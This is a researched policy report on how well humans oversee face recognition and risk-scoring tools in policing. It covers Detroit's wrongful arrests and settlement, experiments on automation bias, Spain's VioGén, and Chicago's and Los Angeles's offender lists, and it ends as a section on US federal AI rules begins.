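Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and a facial recognition search of a poor surveillance image had produced Williams's old driving licence photograph. Police put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and a detective used her identification to get a warrant.

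Like the officers' comparison in the Choudhury case, the line-up was not an independent check on the software. The software had already chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness who knew the thief only from that video was likely to choose him too. Similarly, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search and a line-up in which a carjacking victim picked her photograph.

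Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the agreement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a face search followed by a photo line-up. They may hold such a line-up only if they have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The department must also audit every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

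British guidance also asks for corroboration, but the Home Office has mainly responded to the biased algorithm by saying that a trained user and an investigator look at every match. Under Detroit's rule, another visual comparison doesn't count as corroboration, however many people make it, so Thames Valley's visual assessment could not by itself have justified arresting Choudhury. Detroit's case audit also fills a gap that the British inspectors ran into, because it starts with the warrants and works back to the evidence for each one.

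Detroit's rule means that some guilty people will stay free longer. If police have only a good face match and a willing eyewitness, Detroit's officers must keep investigating, while a British force could, at least in principle, decide that it has enough suspicion for an arrest. Detroit's police department could easily measure this effect if it recorded how many leads it dropped for lack of other evidence, and how many of those leads later proved to have identified the culprit.

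The settlement's effect on wrongful arrests is harder to measure. Only three wrongful arrests linked to face searches in Detroit were publicly known before it, in 2019, 2020 and 2023. At that rate, even if the city had changed nothing, there would be about a one in four chance of no other known case between the settlement and the end of 2026. Someone outside the department would get better evidence by checking a sample of recent warrants for proof that did not depend on the suspect's face.

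Police compliance with facial recognition rules needs continued checking, as New York's experience shows. The city's police department requires human peer review and a supervisor's approval before a match goes to investigators. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports the city watchdog's finding that about 33% of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025 carried a note that no supervisor had reviewed them. The watchdog accepted that the written rules were ambiguous. Some authorised units had also failed to document peer reviews, so it was difficult to tell whether the reviews had happened.

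## Experiments on whether people catch machine errors

Even a complete record of reviews would not show whether the reviewers can tell a right match from a wrong one. Researchers have tested this by giving people machine outputs that the researchers knew to be right or wrong and recording which ones people accepted. Most of the tests used faces or aircraft. The best evidence from real cases comes from judges' decisions on whether to release people before trial.

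### How to measure a reviewer

A reviewer's value depends on what share of wrong outputs they reject and what share of right outputs they keep. Automation bias makes reviewers reject fewer wrong outputs. Algorithm aversion, which is distrust of a machine that deserves more trust, makes them keep fewer right ones and can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer.

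Researchers also compare the accuracy of a person and a machine working together to that of each working alone. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the pair can be more accurate than either alone if the person corrects the machine's errors and defers to the machine when their own judgment is wrong.

That is harder than it sounds when the machine is good. Suppose a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer who catches 5 of its 10 errors but overrules 9 of its 90 right answers leaves only 86 right answers. Review raises accuracy only if

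$$\frac{r}{1-k} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

where $a$ is the machine's accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects and $k$ the share of right outputs the reviewer keeps. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. At 99%, the figure is 99 times. Some loss of accuracy may still be worth accepting, since a wrongful arrest and a missed suspect don't cost the same.

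### Comparing strangers' faces

Reviewers of face matches are at a disadvantage because people are bad at comparing faces they don't know. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. Students approached the officers' desks as if applying for passports, and the officers had ten seconds to compare each student with a photo on a laptop. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photos and accepted 14% of the false ones. Real impostors might fool officers more often, because the researchers had to choose lookalikes from a small group of students.

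Experience made no difference, although some officers had done the job for over twenty years. The officers scored 79% on a standard face-matching test, about the same as the general public's 81%. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong.

Reviewing the results of a database search is harder still, because the software picks the closest lookalikes from a huge number of faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used software from Cognitec, the company whose algorithm British police use to search the PND. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and listed the eight faces most like a passport applicant's. Participants had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was on the list. Half of the lists included the applicant.

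Passport staff who checked such lists every day were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained students and members of the public were right 47.6% of the time. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud.

Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They missed as many true matches as the other groups but picked the wrong person less often, which matters in police work because wrong picks lead to wrongful arrests. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the experiment can't show whether it came from training or natural ability. Individual scores among all the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so a police force could gain a lot by testing its staff and giving this work to those who score best.

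### Seeing the machine's verdict

A reviewer usually knows what the machine has decided. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge whether each of 12 pairs of faces showed the same person. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other.

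| Label shown | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers told faces apart about as well with the labels as without them, but the labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before answering "same". They followed human and computer labels equally, although more of them said they distrusted other people's judgment than said they distrusted a computer's.

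The effect of the labels looks fairly small, but these labels were wrong on easy and hard pairs alike. Real systems are more likely to fail on pairs that people also find difficult. To reflect this, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, placed the machine's errors on the pairs where a real algorithm had been least certain. Their 129 participants saw each of 78 pairs for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the answer of a simulated system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer.

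The machine's verdicts raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but participants would have scored 92.3% by copying every verdict. The published counts imply that, over 78 pairs, the average participant corrected one or two of the machine's six errors and overruled about twelve of its 72 right answers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes the same pattern in five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock.

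Automation bias explains only part of this. By the same rough calculation, participants had answered a little over 40% of the error pairs correctly before they saw the verdict, and about a quarter afterwards. So the verdict misled some people, but most of the errors participants accepted were ones they would have made without it. Warning reviewers about automation bias won't help them with faces they can't tell apart, and for those they need other evidence, such as a travel record or an alibi.

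### Friend or enemy aircraft

Military researchers worry about automation bias too. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, most received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

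People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25% among those who knew a little and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

However, the survey's main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants were also barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit. Somebody who is almost guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly been extensively tested. The survey is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about who relies on it too much.

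In their later study, Kahn and colleagues examined the effect of wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice about one of the easier aircraft, an estimated 8% of the cadets switched to the wrong answer, compared with 18% of the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still being tested.

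This is encouraging for armies, though the cause is unclear. The cadets had military and AI training, but they were also far better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%. The estimates adjust for that difference but can't account for everything else that sets cadets apart. The paper also reports algorithm aversion of about 45% in both groups. That figure seems to include people who had already given the answer the AI then recommended, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

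All of these experiments used a short verdict on a single picture. An intelligence analyst checking a language model's long summary has a different task, because the summary may contain dozens of claims and may omit the most important fact. Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people notice when a machine's output leaves something out. An agency could test its own analysts by removing known facts from some summaries, adding false claims to others, and counting how many of the omissions and false claims they catch.

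### Overseers who knew that the AI discriminated

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination when they know that the AI is biased (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided without AI, a third received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from one that favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

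The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. The participants followed it as often as others followed the fair AI, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overruled it to suit their own preferences.

The overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so they weren't simply rubber-stamping it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit behind the study. They brought their own biases and had little inclination to correct the machine's. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also had a financial reason to do so, because their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and the discriminatory AI was somewhat better at predicting performance (about 91% accurate, against 85%). Police officers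 under pressure to make arrests may face a similar conflict, although no participants worked for the police.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

Researchers ran a randomized trial on real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores for the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one.

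*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) found in preliminary data that risk scores had little overall effect on a judge's decisions. There were signs that the scores made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky, but the researchers saw no substantial effect on racial differences. The scores' recommendations might also have been needlessly severe, in which case the judge was right not to follow them more closely.

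It is difficult to prove whether a judge was right to keep somebody in jail, because nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a method for comparing the judge alone, the judge with the scores and the scores alone, using the Dane County data. *Triage Score* (2026) makes a similar comparison using a randomized trial in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information the judges had, so a hidden fact is less likely to explain both the decision and the outcome.

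*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. So judges don't seem to hand their decisions over to the software, whereas Spanish police officers rarely change the risk scores they receive. The difference may arise because judges have their own file and hearing and must make the decision themselves, while many reviewers only have to approve somebody else's. If judges mostly ignore the scores, though, good scores can't help them much either.

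### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human review can do more harm than good. He cites evidence that people cannot reliably do what these rules expect of them, so the rules give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair system on the assumption that a reviewer will catch its mistakes, then blame the reviewer when somebody gets hurt. In his view, officials would have to ask whether the system was good enough to use at all if they could not rely on human review.

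He would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Britain's response to the biased PND algorithm relied on people to catch false matches, but nobody had published a test of how many they catch, so the response fits Green's argument well. Such a test would cost far less than a new algorithm.

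Defenders of oversight can reply that unaided human judgment may be worse. Hua's participants were less accurate than the machine but much more accurate than they had been without it. If Green's rule kept such a tool out of use, officials would go back to judging without it, and no law requires them to prove that this works. It would be fairer to require the same test of assisted and unaided judgment.

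It is also unclear what would count as proof. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that for many decisions nobody agrees on the right answer against which to judge a reviewer. For example, two experts may define fairness differently. According to the paper, expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that automation bias occurred. The lack of an agreed answer is a serious problem for scores of dangerousness but a much smaller one for face matches, because a face either belongs to the suspect or doesn't. Police forces could therefore meet Green's standard for face recognition long before they could for risk scores.

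A requirement for public approval is harder for secret agencies to meet, although overseers with security clearance could examine the evidence in private. Accuracy aside, some people also want a human to decide because they think a person should answer for an arrest or a killing. Green's point about blame still applies, since it is unfair to blame a reviewer for errors that hardly anyone could have caught.

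### Ways to improve review

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Participants in Hua's experiment and both aircraft studies did this, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The method doesn't prevent automation bias, but it preserves the first answer. In Hua's experiment, people disagreed with the machine on a little over 40% of its errors at first, but on only about a quarter in the end. An agency could send every initial disagreement to a specialist to catch more errors. Specialists would have many cases to review, because untrained participants initially disagreed with the machine on about a third of all pairs. Hua and colleagues note that combining independent human and machine judgments by a statistical rule has outperformed either alone.

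A second reviewer should not know what the first one decided, since Howard's volunteers followed human labels as readily as computer ones. In that experiment, reviewers who saw no label accepted 70% of true matches and 19% of false ones, so one such reviewer multiplies the odds that an accepted match is right by 3.7. If a second reviewer must also agree, the odds are multiplied by about 11 when that reviewer knows the first said "same", and by about 14 otherwise. Both figures assume that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, so they are too optimistic for lookalikes such as Alvi Choudhury and the burglar police mistook him for. Requiring both reviewers to agree would also miss about half of the true matches.

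Planted errors show how well reviewers catch mistakes, though they don't directly improve decisions. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into passport checks, but did not test this. A precise estimate requires many planted cases. If a reviewer rejects 40 of 50 planted false alerts, the true rejection rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. Planted cases could also give staff the feedback that passport officers lack. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, along with guidance on when to override the AI.

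None of these experiments required reviewers to give written reasons, so the case for requiring them rests mostly on common sense. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues favors measures that make people check the output independently, and suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A reviewer who writes "strong resemblance" has only repeated the match. A useful form would require a fact that did not come from the software, such as where the suspect was on the day of the crime. An agency could test this by requiring such reasons in a random half of cases and planting the same errors in both halves.

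Some evidence supports limiting reviewers' caseloads. Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people got worse at spotting mismatched faces over a long session and under time pressure. But looking at the same pair of pictures for longer doesn't help much. With the machine's advice, Hua's participants were right 77.6% of the time after two seconds and 79.8% after ten. Extra time is more useful if reviewers spend it looking for other evidence.

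### Minutes per alert

Suppose a police unit receives 480 alerts a day, 40 of them correct. Its four reviewers each spend six hours a day on alerts, a total of 1,440 minutes, or three minutes per alert. That is enough time to compare the pictures but not to look up anything else. A check that includes other records takes 12 minutes, so the reviewers could check only 120 alerts a day this way.

The unit could hire twelve more people or raise the match threshold. If raising it cut true and false alerts in the same proportions as going from 0.80 to 0.85 did in the National Physical Laboratory's test, about 39 true alerts and 33 false ones would remain. The table assumes that reviewers keep 95% of true alerts however long they spend, and reject 20% of false alerts in three-minute reviews and 90% in twelve-minute reviews.

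| Arrangement | Alerts to review | Minutes each | Staff hours a day | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers, old threshold | 480 | 3 | 24 | 38 | 352 | 10% |
| Sixteen reviewers, old threshold | 480 | 12 | 96 | 38 | 44 | 46% |
| Four reviewers, higher threshold | 72 | 12 | 14 | 37 | 3 | 92% |

With the higher threshold, the original four reviewers do better than sixteen did before and have time to spare. The real result would probably be worse, because the remaining false alerts would be the closest lookalikes and reviewers would catch fewer of them. If they caught only half, about 70% of the alerts left after review would be right, still far better than 46%. Blurred pictures are a bigger concern, because with them a higher threshold could remove many more true alerts than it did in the laboratory. This may have happened when British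 police raised their threshold.

Agencies that are short of reviewers may also drop human review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, as saying that the government no longer has the resources for it. He would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. That may be reasonable for routine computer work, where staff can often reverse a mistake, but it is much less so for an arrest, or for a military strike, where people review a target in seconds according to some disputed reports.

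## Police risk scores in Spain, Chicago and Los Angeles

Risk scores are harder to audit than face matches. If police guard a woman with a high score and nobody attacks her, an auditor can't tell whether the score was wrong or the guard worked. Spanish police score the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Chicago's police scored people's chances of being involved in a shooting, and the Los Angeles police ranked people they considered chronic offenders. The Spanish system is still running, but both American programs ended in 2019.

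### How VioGén works

Spain launched its system, VioGén, in July 2007. By January 2025 police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which contains the current rules. When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form about the violence, the man, the woman and any children, marking each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known". The woman never fills in the form herself, and the officer should check her account against witnesses, relatives and documents. Police must have a score before she leaves the station, and they can correct the form for up to 72 hours.

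A formula then assigns one of four levels: low, medium, high or extreme. The ministry says the system involves no machine learning and the cut-offs between levels don't shift as it runs. By some definitions that isn't AI, but officers still have to decide whether to trust the output. A fixed formula should be easy to audit, because anyone who has it can recalculate a score. But the psychologist in charge of VioGén, Juan José López Ossorio, declined to disclose the exact formula, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020).

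Each risk level comes with compulsory police measures. At the lowest levels, AlgorithmWatch reports, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time. At the highest, they give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her house. The level also sets the deadline for the next assessment, which is 72 hours at extreme risk, seven days at high, 30 days at medium and 60 or 90 days at low. Officers can raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture, but the rules don't allow them to lower it.

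### Why a low score is the graver mistake

A false negative in this system is a woman whom police treat as fairly safe and whom somebody then attacks or kills. A false positive mostly wastes police time, although it can also mean that officers watch a man who was no longer a threat. Suppose that leaving a woman unprotected before an attack does $c$ times as much harm as protecting a woman nobody would have attacked. If her chance of being attacked is $p$ and protection works, the expected harm is $pc$ without protection and $1-p$ with it, so police should protect her when

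$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If $c$ is 99, protection makes sense at any risk above 1%. Most people think a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed one. If $c$ is 0.1 for an arrest, the risk would have to exceed 91%. The same score can therefore be high enough to justify an alarm button but far too low to justify an arrest.

The rule that officers may only raise a risk level fits this reasoning, since an officer's mistake can waste protection but can't reduce what the formula assigned. The reasoning has a limit, because an officer sent to guard one house unnecessarily is unavailable to guard another.

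Officers can change VioGén's automatic risk score, but in a 2014 study cited by AlgorithmWatch, they kept it in 95% of cases. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure and concludes that an algorithm is in effect making the decision. The figure predates the 2016, 2019 and 2025 versions of the rules, so current practice may differ. A 95% rate also doesn't measure whether officers defer too much. If 10 of 1,000 women with low scores were in serious danger and officers raised 50 scores, careful officers could find all 10 women, while officers choosing at random would probably find one or none. In both cases, officers would have kept the automatic score 95% of the time.

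A better test would mix the files of women scored as low risk who later suffered serious attacks with similar files of women who didn't. Experienced officers would then score all the files without knowing the outcomes. If they identified the attacked women much more often than the formula had, the original officers probably missed something they could have seen.

Eticas, which audits algorithms, had offered the ministry a free and confidential audit several times since 2018. The ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing, so in 2021 Eticas started an external audit, using reverse engineering and interviews. It found that only 35% of women knew their risk score, and 80% of those it interviewed reported problems with the system. Women with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, so the 80% may not hold for everyone. elDiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm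 against gender violence* (2022) lists other complaints from the audit, including rigid questions and too little weight on psychological violence. The audit also found that assessments took available police resources into account. If so, some scores were lower than the danger warranted because too few officers were available.

Lobna Hemid was one of the women with a low score. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 747*, the score reportedly led to inadequate protection, and her husband murdered her. A New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), covers her case. The women the reporters interviewed rarely knew that an algorithm had played a part in their cases.

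Even an accurate formula can give a low score to a woman who is later killed. If 500,000 women had low scores and one in 10,000 of them were killed, there would be 50 deaths. To judge the formula, outsiders need to know the rate of serious attacks at each risk level and what protection police actually gave. The Star reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and has refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm.

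### What Spain changed in 2025

Spanish police have used new software, VioGén-2, since October 2024, and new rules followed in mid-2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. An official quoted by the ministry says that new indicators and better calibration reduce the risk of error. That may be true, but it is the government's own claim, and checking it would require the same unpublished data.

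The most visible change is the removal of a fifth level, "no appreciable risk". Spain's Ministry of the Interior concedes that the label did not fit what happened later, since some women at that level suffered attacks that could be serious. These women are now rated "low", which keeps them in the system with regular reassessments. Removing the misleading label makes women safer only if the protective measures change too.

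The rules on information could matter more. Police must now tell each woman her risk level in a way that leaves a legal record, and explain the main indicators in her case and the specific dangers she faces. New information that could affect the score requires a new assessment. A woman who learns that the officer marked "no" for death threats can therefore contest the result in practice by correcting the form.

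Officers must also record in the system when they can't provide the measures a risk level requires, which should help keep police shortages separate from the estimate of danger. After each killing or attempted killing, a specialist police unit must add a full report on the case. But the same ministry directorate runs and supervises VioGén-2, so these reports will be of limited use as an audit unless somebody else can read them.

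### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police began using risk models in 2012, and in March 2013 they sent district commanders a list of 426 people. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The first model estimated a person's risk of being murdered, not of committing murder. It counted the homicide victims among people who had been arrested with that person, and among people who had been arrested with those co-arrestees. Headquarters staff then adjusted the list by hand.

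Commanders received hardly any guidance on what to do with the names. Most told officers to visit the people listed or make contact when they noticed them. Over the next year Chicago had 405 homicides, and three of the victims were on the list. Listed people were no less likely to become victims than a matched comparison group, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police told the researchers that after shootings, officers looked through this list of possible victims for suspects.

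These results are uncertain. The arrest figure is based on nine listed people and five in the comparison group, and the published standard error implies a plausible range of about 1.2 to 6.7 times. For the risk of being murdered, the range is from about a quarter of the comparison group's risk to nearly four times as much. The study detected no protective effect from the pilot, but it was too small to rule out a real benefit or harm.

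Only 0.7% of the people on the list died by homicide that year. By the formula above, acting on the list makes sense only if missing a victim is at least 140 times as harmful as acting on somebody who would not have been killed, and only if the action works. An offer of work and housing would probably pass that test. Results for America's *Using data to improve public safety* describes something similar in Chicago, where researchers referred people at high risk to a community organisation instead of the police. Repeated police visits are harder to justify because they are more intrusive and the pilot gave no sign that they prevented shootings.

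Chicago's programme had grown to cover 399,412 people by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the offence was minor, but people who had been shot and never arrested did not. Later versions of the model used the number of times a person had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence and weapons, and their age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher. One version also used drug arrests and gang membership.

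The inspector general found that the department did not update the scores from August 2016 to January 2019. Some records listed crimes dated after the person's death. All sworn officers could look up the scores, and nobody monitored how they used them. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access, but the department had shared scores with the sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors. One district commander estimated that about 95% of scored people were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16.3% as confirmed members.

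Police used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", visits that offered social services but could also lead to harsher charges after a later arrest. The scores were also one of ten possible criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution. Arrests counted towards a score even when prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. The advisory mentions no procedure for seeing or disputing a score, so an acquitted man had no obvious way to get the arrest removed from his.

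### The LASER list in Los Angeles

Los Angeles used simple arithmetic instead of a statistical model. Operation LASER began in 2011 and combined extra patrols in places with a lot of gun crime with a list of "chronic offenders". The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the points system that police used from 2017:

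| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 |
| Each arrest for a violent crime in the last two years | 5 |
| Each incident involving a gun in the last two years | 5 |
| Each "quality police contact" in the last two years | 1 |

Each police area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points. Like a face search without a match threshold, this method always produces names, however few dangerous people live in the area. Analysts produced bulletins with each person's photograph, address and cars. Officers could then send a letter, check for warrants or knock on the door. The standard bulletin included a warning that being on the list was not a legal reason to stop or arrest anybody.

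Points for police contacts could lead to more points, because a bulletin encouraged officers to look for a person, and a recorded contact could add a point that kept that person on the list. Staff told the inspector general that only contacts involving a gun counted, but no document defined which contacts counted. Some people had between 20 and 45 such contacts, and 45 contacts earned as many points as nine arrests for violence.

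The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General reviewed the full database of 637 people and visited eight areas. It found 112 people with no points, apparently because some areas had ignored the system and listed people whom officers suggested. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. This figure may overstate the problem because the inspectors calculated it from points that covered only two years, and some people may have had older violent records. However, three of the eight areas had listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes, and one area's bulletins included instructions to stop the person.

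No rule required police to send listed people a letter, and four of the eight areas did so. Listed people had no way to appeal. The inspectors found only one misconduct complaint that seemed to arise from the list, but this is weak evidence of fair treatment because many listed people may not have known they were on it. The inspectors also found that most listed people had few or no contacts with police under the programme, often because officers couldn't find them. The programme therefore probably intruded on people less than its critics feared, but the records were too poor to be sure.

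### The evidence in favour of the tools

Police have a reasonable argument for focusing on a few people, because violence is very concentrated. In the RAND data, about 18,000 Chicagoans had been arrested with a later homicide victim or were one step removed. They made up well under 1% of residents but about 17% of homicide victims. The model's developers reported that a later version did much better than the pilot, and that 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. A risk that high could justify an expensive effort to help someone, but Chicago Office of Inspector General staff found that nobody had independently evaluated versions 2 to 5.

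Los Angeles police cite results from the Newton area, where LASER started. Homicides there fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, and violent crime fell significantly in Newton but not in 18 comparison areas. Chance doesn't usually produce a drop of 20 homicides in a year, so something probably changed in Newton. But the research partner that helped design LASER also evaluated it, and the programme combined the list with extra patrols, so the result can't show that the list helped. Citywide, violent crime fell by 5% in the patrol zones from 2017 to 2018, compared with 4% outside them. About half of the recorded patrol time came from parked, empty police cars.

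The evidence is stronger for predicting places than for predicting people. In a randomized experiment in three Los Angeles areas, patrols sent to locations chosen by the PredPol software reduced expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction achieved with locations chosen by human analysts. The software's developers co-wrote that study. Chicago's police also opened centres where analysts and officers share live crime data, and Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019) cites a RAND estimate that districts can expect crime to fall by 4% to nearly 15% after opening one. Neither result supports scoring individuals, where a wrong prediction can affect a person's court case rather than just waste some patrol time.

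### Late audits with limited powers

| | VioGén | Strategic Subject List | LASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use began | 2007 | 2012 | 2011 |
| Outside examination | Eticas, from 2021 | Saunders and colleagues, 2016; inspector general, 2020 | Inspector general, 2019 |
| Access | Interviews and reverse engineering | Police data, documents and staff | Database, documents, staff and site visits |
| Power over the police | None | Recommendations | Recommendations to the civilian Police Commission |

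Police in all three places had used their systems for years before any outsider published an examination of them. Los Angeles held its review because campaigners asked for one. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* traces it to a critical report by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in May 2018. The commission ordered the review that August. In Chicago, evaluators were involved from the start but couldn't keep up. By the time RAND published its study of version 1, the department said it was already using version 5. Requiring each new version to be tested before police used it would have solved this, but it would also have delayed any improvements.

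Auditors with better access produced more useful findings. Eticas could show what women experienced but not how often the formula was wrong. The city inspectors had access to the databases and found missing points and outdated scores, but they did not measure how well the scores predicted violence. The Chicago office explained that it called the scores "unreliable" in the everyday rather than the statistical sense. None of the auditors could order the police to stop using the scores.

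### What survived the programmes

The Los Angeles police suspended the chronic offender list in August 2018, as the review was starting. The inspector general recommended notifying people on any future list and letting them appeal, and the department planned to do both. In April 2019, commissioners questioned the strategy at a public meeting, and the police chief, Michel Moore, ended LASER the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The audit was not binding, but it gave the commissioners specific figures to ask about. Moore did not abandon the wider approach, having told the commission a month earlier that data-driven strategies improve policing, CBS News reports.

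The auditors deserve less credit for ending the risk models in Chicago, where money may have mattered more than criticism. The police department shut down its models on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended and before the inspector general published anything. It had made no plan to pay for them and did not yet have its own copy of the algorithm, which a university had built. Custom notifications continued, so people whom police picked by other means could still face harsher charges after a later arrest. The inspector general therefore asked the department to delete the old scores and to check whether its remaining methods for picking people had any evidence behind them.

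*Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a 2024 presentation by Hollywood, one of the RAND evaluators, argues that the public misunderstood Chicago's models, which mainly predicted who would be a victim, and that such systems are now very rare in American policing. His evidence for their rarity includes an internet search, which would not find a list that a police force has not made public. He also describes a sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, that scored people on arrests and suspicions and sent deputies to visit them, with some reports of harassment. An officer can produce similar scores in a spreadsheet without buying special software, so rules that cover only "predictive" or "AI" systems might not apply to this kind of scoring.

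## US Homeland Security and the federal rules for high-impact AI

The main US rules on government AI cover most AI that federal agencies use, however simple the model, but exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. A points system like the one in Los Angeles would therefore probably fall outside them. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the rules in a memorandum usually known as M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a hard test of the rules because a wrong output there can lead to a search, a missed flight or detention. The department includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers.

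### What changed between the two memorandums

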